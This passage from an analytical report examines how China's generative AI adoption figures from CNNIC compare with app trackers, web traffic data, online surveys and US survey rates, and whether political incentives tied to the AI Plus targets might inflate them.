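The Chinese trackers support CNNIC on this point. QuestMobile's count for AI-native apps rose by nearly three-quarters between September 2025 and May 2026. Xsignal, another Chinese data firm, found that use of AI chatbot apps in China grew by 65% in the first half of 2026 (虎嗅网, *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告*, 2026). Doubao, with 468 million monthly users, and Qwen, with 180 million, accounted for 88.7% of the net growth among the 50 largest AI apps.

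Xsignal's figure for Doubao is about 18% above QuestMobile's estimate for the same month, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But growth on this scale is hard to reconcile with an increase of 0.1 points in AI use. Much of the growth was in an app that Microsoft does not track, on phones that Microsoft does not observe directly. The flat trend in Microsoft's estimates since mid-2025 is therefore poor evidence that AI use in China has stopped growing.

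### Website traffic

Liu and Wang's 2024 study for the World Bank, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, instead measures visits to websites. According to Misra and colleagues, it compares economies by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, using data from the analytics firm Semrush. That comparison provides very little information about China because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and visits through a VPN may appear under another country.

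Adding Chinese chatbots to the list would help, but counts of website visitors would still leave out app use. Even a perfect count would miss about two-thirds of the AI users in CNNIC's December 2025 survey. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has the same limit because it uses web traffic data from Similarweb.

Website traffic data probably miss more AI use in China than in most other countries. Xsignal found that growth in China in the first half of 2026 came overwhelmingly from mobile apps, while outside China AI apps grew by 35% and AI websites by 26%. Comparisons based on websites therefore tend to understate China's use relative to countries where people use chatbots in a browser at work. Traffic data also count visits rather than people, so one person who opens a chatbot 50 times a month can count as much as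 50 people who each open it once.

Misra and colleagues checked their ranking against the World Bank's and compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". Neither check works for China, where Google's search engine is blocked too. The agreement they found for other countries is a reason to trust AI User Share there, but not in China.

One of the paper's calculations for China also relies on official Chinese statistics. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI is used by 15.4% of the working-age population and 16.7% of people with internet access, which implies that about 92% of people are online. Their internet access data came from the ITU, and the 92% is close to the 91.8% that CNNIC reports for the ITU indicator and well above CNNIC's own penetration rate of 80.1%.

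### Online surveys

Multi-country opinion surveys often produce much higher rates of AI use than telemetry does. Many of these surveys recruit from online panels, which are lists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. Joining a panel requires an internet connection, some spare time and confidence with online forms. In China, these requirements favour urban, more educated and younger adults, who are also the most likely to use AI.

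CNNIC put generative AI use in December 2025 at 42.8% nationally but about 74% among internet users aged 20 to 39. A panel made up mostly of young adults could therefore show a rate of 70% or more even if CNNIC's national figure were correct.

Survey firms can weight their results by age and sex, which removes part of this bias. Weighting by education and by urban or rural residence would remove more, but only if the panel includes enough villagers and people with little schooling. Those who join may still be unusually comfortable with technology. Weighting cannot remove this bias, which CNNIC's telephone survey may share to a lesser degree.

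Differences in what surveys ask, and whom, can add to the difference in rates. Some surveys ask about AI in general, which can include translation, face recognition or video recommendations, and others ask only employees about AI at work. CNNIC asks about generative AI and includes children and pensioners. A high rate in an online survey of Chinese employees therefore neither contradicts nor confirms CNNIC's much lower national rate.

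## Political incentives and the use of the figures abroad

Differences in method explain most of the gaps between CNNIC's count and those of QuestMobile and Microsoft. But CNNIC belongs to a government that promotes AI and has set national targets for its adoption, so political pressure could also raise the count.

### CNNIC's place in the state

CNNIC is a public institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs industrial and telecoms policy. A company profile on the jobs site Jobui describes it as a research institution directly under the ministry. Older accounts differ because CNNIC's parent body has changed. CNNIC's *ICANN New gTLD Application* (2012), addressed to the body that coordinates the world's domain names, gives its legal name as the Computer Network Information Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CNNIC later spent several years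 under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before moving to MIIT.

State authorities decided in 1997 that CNNIC should lead the national internet survey, according to CNNIC's *第 52 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2023). In that report's preface, CNNIC thanks MIIT, the CAC (under its Communist Party name), the National Bureau of Statistics and the Communist Youth League for their guidance. CNNIC still thanked the CAC in the preface to its 55th report, in January 2025, but not in the preface to its 56th. However, an appendix to the 57th report lists the CAC among the organisations that supported the data.

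The same appendix lists Baidu, a Douyin company and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, all of which have AI products to promote. CNNIC does not explain there what each organisation supplied. Many of the companies listed deal in domain names, which the report also covers, so the list is not evidence that AI companies influenced the survey. The word "guidance" could mean anything from comments on a draft to approval of the results.

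MIIT has the clearest conflict of interest. It supervises CNNIC, which measures AI use, and also runs programmes to increase that use, including a plan for AI in manufacturing that CNNIC describes in its 57th report.

### What the AI Plus targets measure

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the national targets in August 2025 in an opinion on "AI Plus", its policy for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. The council wants the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The council did not specify in the opinion whether the rate is a share of people, devices or companies.

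CNNIC's penetration rate measures something different from the first target, because a person who asks a chatbot one question on a website counts as a user even without owning a new device or running an agent. Shortening the target to "70% AI adoption" makes it look like a target for CNNIC's rate. CNNIC opens the AI chapter of its 57th report with the policy and arranges its examples of AI applications under the policy's six areas, but it never compares its 42.8% penetration rate with either target.

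The 90% target would also make little sense as a share of the whole population, which is how CNNIC calculates its rate, because that includes infants and people who are not online. Internet penetration was 80.1% in December 2025, after rising 7.1 percentage points in four years. At that pace it would reach about 89% at the end of 2030, so the AI rate would fall short of 90% even if every internet user in China used generative AI.

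CNNIC's rate could also reach the 2027 target. It rose by about 6 points in the second half of 2025 and by at least 7 in the first half of 2026. Three more half-years at 7 points each would take it from 50% to 71%. Officials who wanted good news could therefore use CNNIC's rate unaltered.

They could also choose a different measure. CNNIC's survey implies that 18% of the population used a phone maker's assistant in the second half of 2025, while QuestMobile's count of assistant users in May 2026 is about 59% of its count of mobile internet users. Because the target is so loosely defined, choosing a convenient measure would be easier than falsifying a survey, and harder to criticise.

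The timing also makes a simple link between the targets and the figures less likely. CNNIC's count doubled in the survey for June 2025, two months before the State Council issued the targets. But CNNIC did not publish the new total until that autumn, and the government had been promoting AI Plus since 2024.

### Reasons to suspect inflation

CNNIC presents its results as national achievements. In the preface to its 57th report, it describes the growth of China's networks, online retail and AI as a dazzling report card for the five-year plan that ended in 2025. Such language is routine in Chinese official documents and does not make the figures false, but it shows which results CNNIC hopes to find.

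Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) presents the June 2026 figures as two milestones, more than 700 million users and a penetration rate above 50%. These thresholds are almost the same, since half of China's population of about 1.405 billion is just over 702 million. CNNIC's stated sampling error is about 9 million people. If the unrounded count was only a few million above the 50% threshold, the survey could not establish that China had passed it.

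In the same article, Xinhua reports that demand for smart devices was being released "at a faster speed", citing the finding that 38.7% of internet users had bought one online in the past six months. The share in CNNIC's previous survey was 39.4%. The change is too small to count as a real fall, but it does not show demand accelerating.

Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) describes another selective comparison in the CNNIC report, in which the top six models in a "mainstream" global usage ranking were all Chinese. The ranking comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps.

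More seriously, CNNIC does not publish its microdata, the anonymised answers of individual respondents, so outside researchers cannot recalculate the total, try different weights or check whether the jump among under-20s came from a few unusual provinces. CNNIC also withholds the questionnaire and the sample size.

The count could be inflated without anyone inventing answers. Interviewers could read out a longer list of product names, or CNNIC could choose whichever of several defensible sets of weights gives the highest count. Staff could make such choices in good faith and still lean towards the result their ministry would welcome. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published tables would not reveal it if it had.

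### Falling figures for other services

CNNIC does publish unwelcome numbers. Of the 14 online services in the main table of the 57th report, nine had fewer users in December 2025 than a year earlier. The number of online education users, which CNNIC covers elsewhere in the report, also fell. The table below shows the five largest falls.

| Service | Dec. 2023 (millions) | Dec. 2024 (millions) | Dec. 2025 (millions) |
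|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 827 | 878 | 782 |
| Online shopping | 915 | 974 | 937 |
| Online literature | 520 | 575 | 526 |
| Travel booking | 509 | 548 | 515 |
| Online education | 350 | 355 | 327 |

The fall in online shopping is the strongest evidence against political adjustment of the figures. The government was trying hard to raise consumer spending in 2025, so a publisher that adjusted its results to suit policy would probably not have reported a loss of 37 million online shoppers.

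CNNIC played down the fall in online shopping users. Its headline figures give the annual increase for social networks, messaging, video, food delivery, games and generative AI, but only the number of users for shopping, the one service listed that shrank. CNNIC also writes above the main table that user numbers for typical applications grew further, although most of the applications in the table lost users. Its bias here is in what it chooses to emphasise, since the table does include the declines.

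These falls are only partial evidence that CNNIC reported AI use honestly. No national target depends on the number of people who read novels online, so CNNIC had little reason to inflate it. The fall in search fits the claim that AI use is rising, and CNNIC attributes part of it to AI search products. Someone who wanted a higher AI figure could have changed only the AI question.

Some of the falls may not be real, either. All five services gained users in 2024 and lost them in 2025, which suggests that the December 2024 sample happened to include unusually active internet users. Retail data also cast doubt on the fall in online shoppers. The National Bureau of Statistics reported that online sales grew by 8.6% in 2025, so if the number of shoppers really fell by 3.9%, average spending per shopper must have risen by about 13%. That is possible, but an overcount of shoppers in 2024 is at least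 as likely. Publishing noisy results without smoothing them is a good sign in a statistical office, but a weaker one than publishing a real decline.

CNNIC leads with the internet penetration rate of 80.1% from its own survey and puts the more flattering ITU figure of 91.8% in an appendix. Foreign researchers are still likely to use the ITU figure when they compare countries.

CNNIC's method of collecting data gives some further reason to trust its figures. Chinese economic statistics have often been distorted because local officials reported the figures on which their superiors judged them. In CNNIC's survey, interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, so local officials have no obvious way to inflate the results. Any deliberate inflation would have to happen centrally, in the questionnaire or the weighting.

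### Checks against other surveys

Researchers could check CNNIC's internet figures against the China Family Panel Studies, a Peking University project that follows the same families over time and asks about internet use. Unlike CNNIC, the project releases anonymised individual records to researchers.

A fair comparison must account for CNNIC's age limits and six-month window. For adults, the figure to test is the 921 million internet users aged 20 and over implied by CNNIC's age shares.

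Agreement on internet use would support CNNIC's sampling and weighting, but not its questions about AI. The data from QuestMobile and Microsoft are still the better check on those questions.

### How the figures reach readers abroad

Chinese state media publish CNNIC's count of generative AI users in several languages. 人民網日本語版's *中国の生成AIユーザーが7億人超に 最新報告* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily, attributes the figure of 700 million to a separate CNNIC report on generative AI, written by its policy and international cooperation institute. Xinhua and Yicai Global reported the same number in English. Neither English article mentions that one use in six months is enough to be counted as a user, or that the 50% figure is a share of the whole population. Readers abroad can easily mistake the number for a count of regular users.

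China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) defines the figures more carefully. It describes the 602 million as people who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months and the 42.8% as a share of the population. It does not discount the figures for political bias and states that "the user count is real".

The newsletter also calls CNNIC's report an authoritative census and the closest Chinese equivalent to the work of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The report is actually a sample survey. CNNIC covers similar subjects to Pew but is much less open about its methods, whereas Pew publishes its questionnaires, sample sizes and, after a delay, its data.

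AIport questions Microsoft's low figure rather than CNNIC's high one. Microsoft's figure comes from separate data with serious gaps in China, not from reducing CNNIC's count to correct for suspected inflation, so it does not prove that the official number is exaggerated.

China Innovation Watch argues that the user count is the wrong basis for judging competition between the two countries, and gives more weight to industrial use. It reports that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, and concludes that Chinese manufacturers may be building a productivity lead that Western rivals cannot match. But the newsletter also says that the nearly fivefold rise "warrants scrutiny".

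The 47.5% figure in CNNIC's 57th report comes from the market research firm IDC, not from the telephone survey. China's main economic planning agency had already cited it in August 2025, so it cannot describe the whole of that year. According to Yicai Global, CNNIC reported in September 2026 that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI technologies by June. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the second is more recent and "AI technologies" is the wider category, so it should be the higher of the two. The newsletter therefore bases its boldest conclusion on a less reliable number than the user count it sets aside.

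### Comparing the United States with China

China Innovation Watch also compares adoption in the United States (54.6%) and China (42.8%) and concludes that China is behind. It attributes the American figure to a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The bank published the result in November, but the data come from the August 2025 round of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

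| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 54.6% | 42.8% |
| Share of | adults aged 18 to 64 | the whole population, including infants |
| Date | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Question | whether people use generative AI, at work or outside it | whether people used it at least once in the past half-year |
| Method | online survey | telephone survey |

The difference in age range makes China's rate look too low. CNNIC's survey implies 412 million users aged 20 to 59 in December 2025. Suppose half of the internet users aged 10 to 19 were at least 15, and this older half used AI at the average rate for under-20s. Suppose also that half of the AI users over 60 were under 65. Including both groups would add about 76 million users, for a total of 488 million, or 50% of the population aged 15 to 64. The gap with the United States would then shrink from 12 percentage points to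 less than 5.

Adjusting for the difference in dates widens the gap again, because China had four more months to gain users. The same calculation for June 2025 gives a Chinese rate of about 41%. If growth was steady after that, the rate in August was around 44%, and the gap is back to almost 11 points. The two errors nearly cancel out, so the published gap is close to the adjusted one.

The wording of the questions probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Someone who tried a chatbot once in July and never went back counts as a user in CNNIC's December survey, but might well answer "no" when asked whether she uses generative AI. The survey methods have the opposite effect, since online surveys tend to overstate AI use. Both effects are hard to quantify.

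Another approach is to convert the American figure into a share of the whole population. About 60% of Americans are aged 18 to 64, so users in that age group make up about 33% of the population. The American rate would match China's 42.8% if a quarter of children and people over 64 also used generative AI. The survey did not cover either group, so its results don't show which country had the higher rate by CNNIC's definition.

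Comparing the newer Chinese figure of over 50% with the same 54.6% would be even more misleading. The American rate had risen by about 10 points in the year to August 2025, and by June 2026 the 54.6% figure was ten months old.
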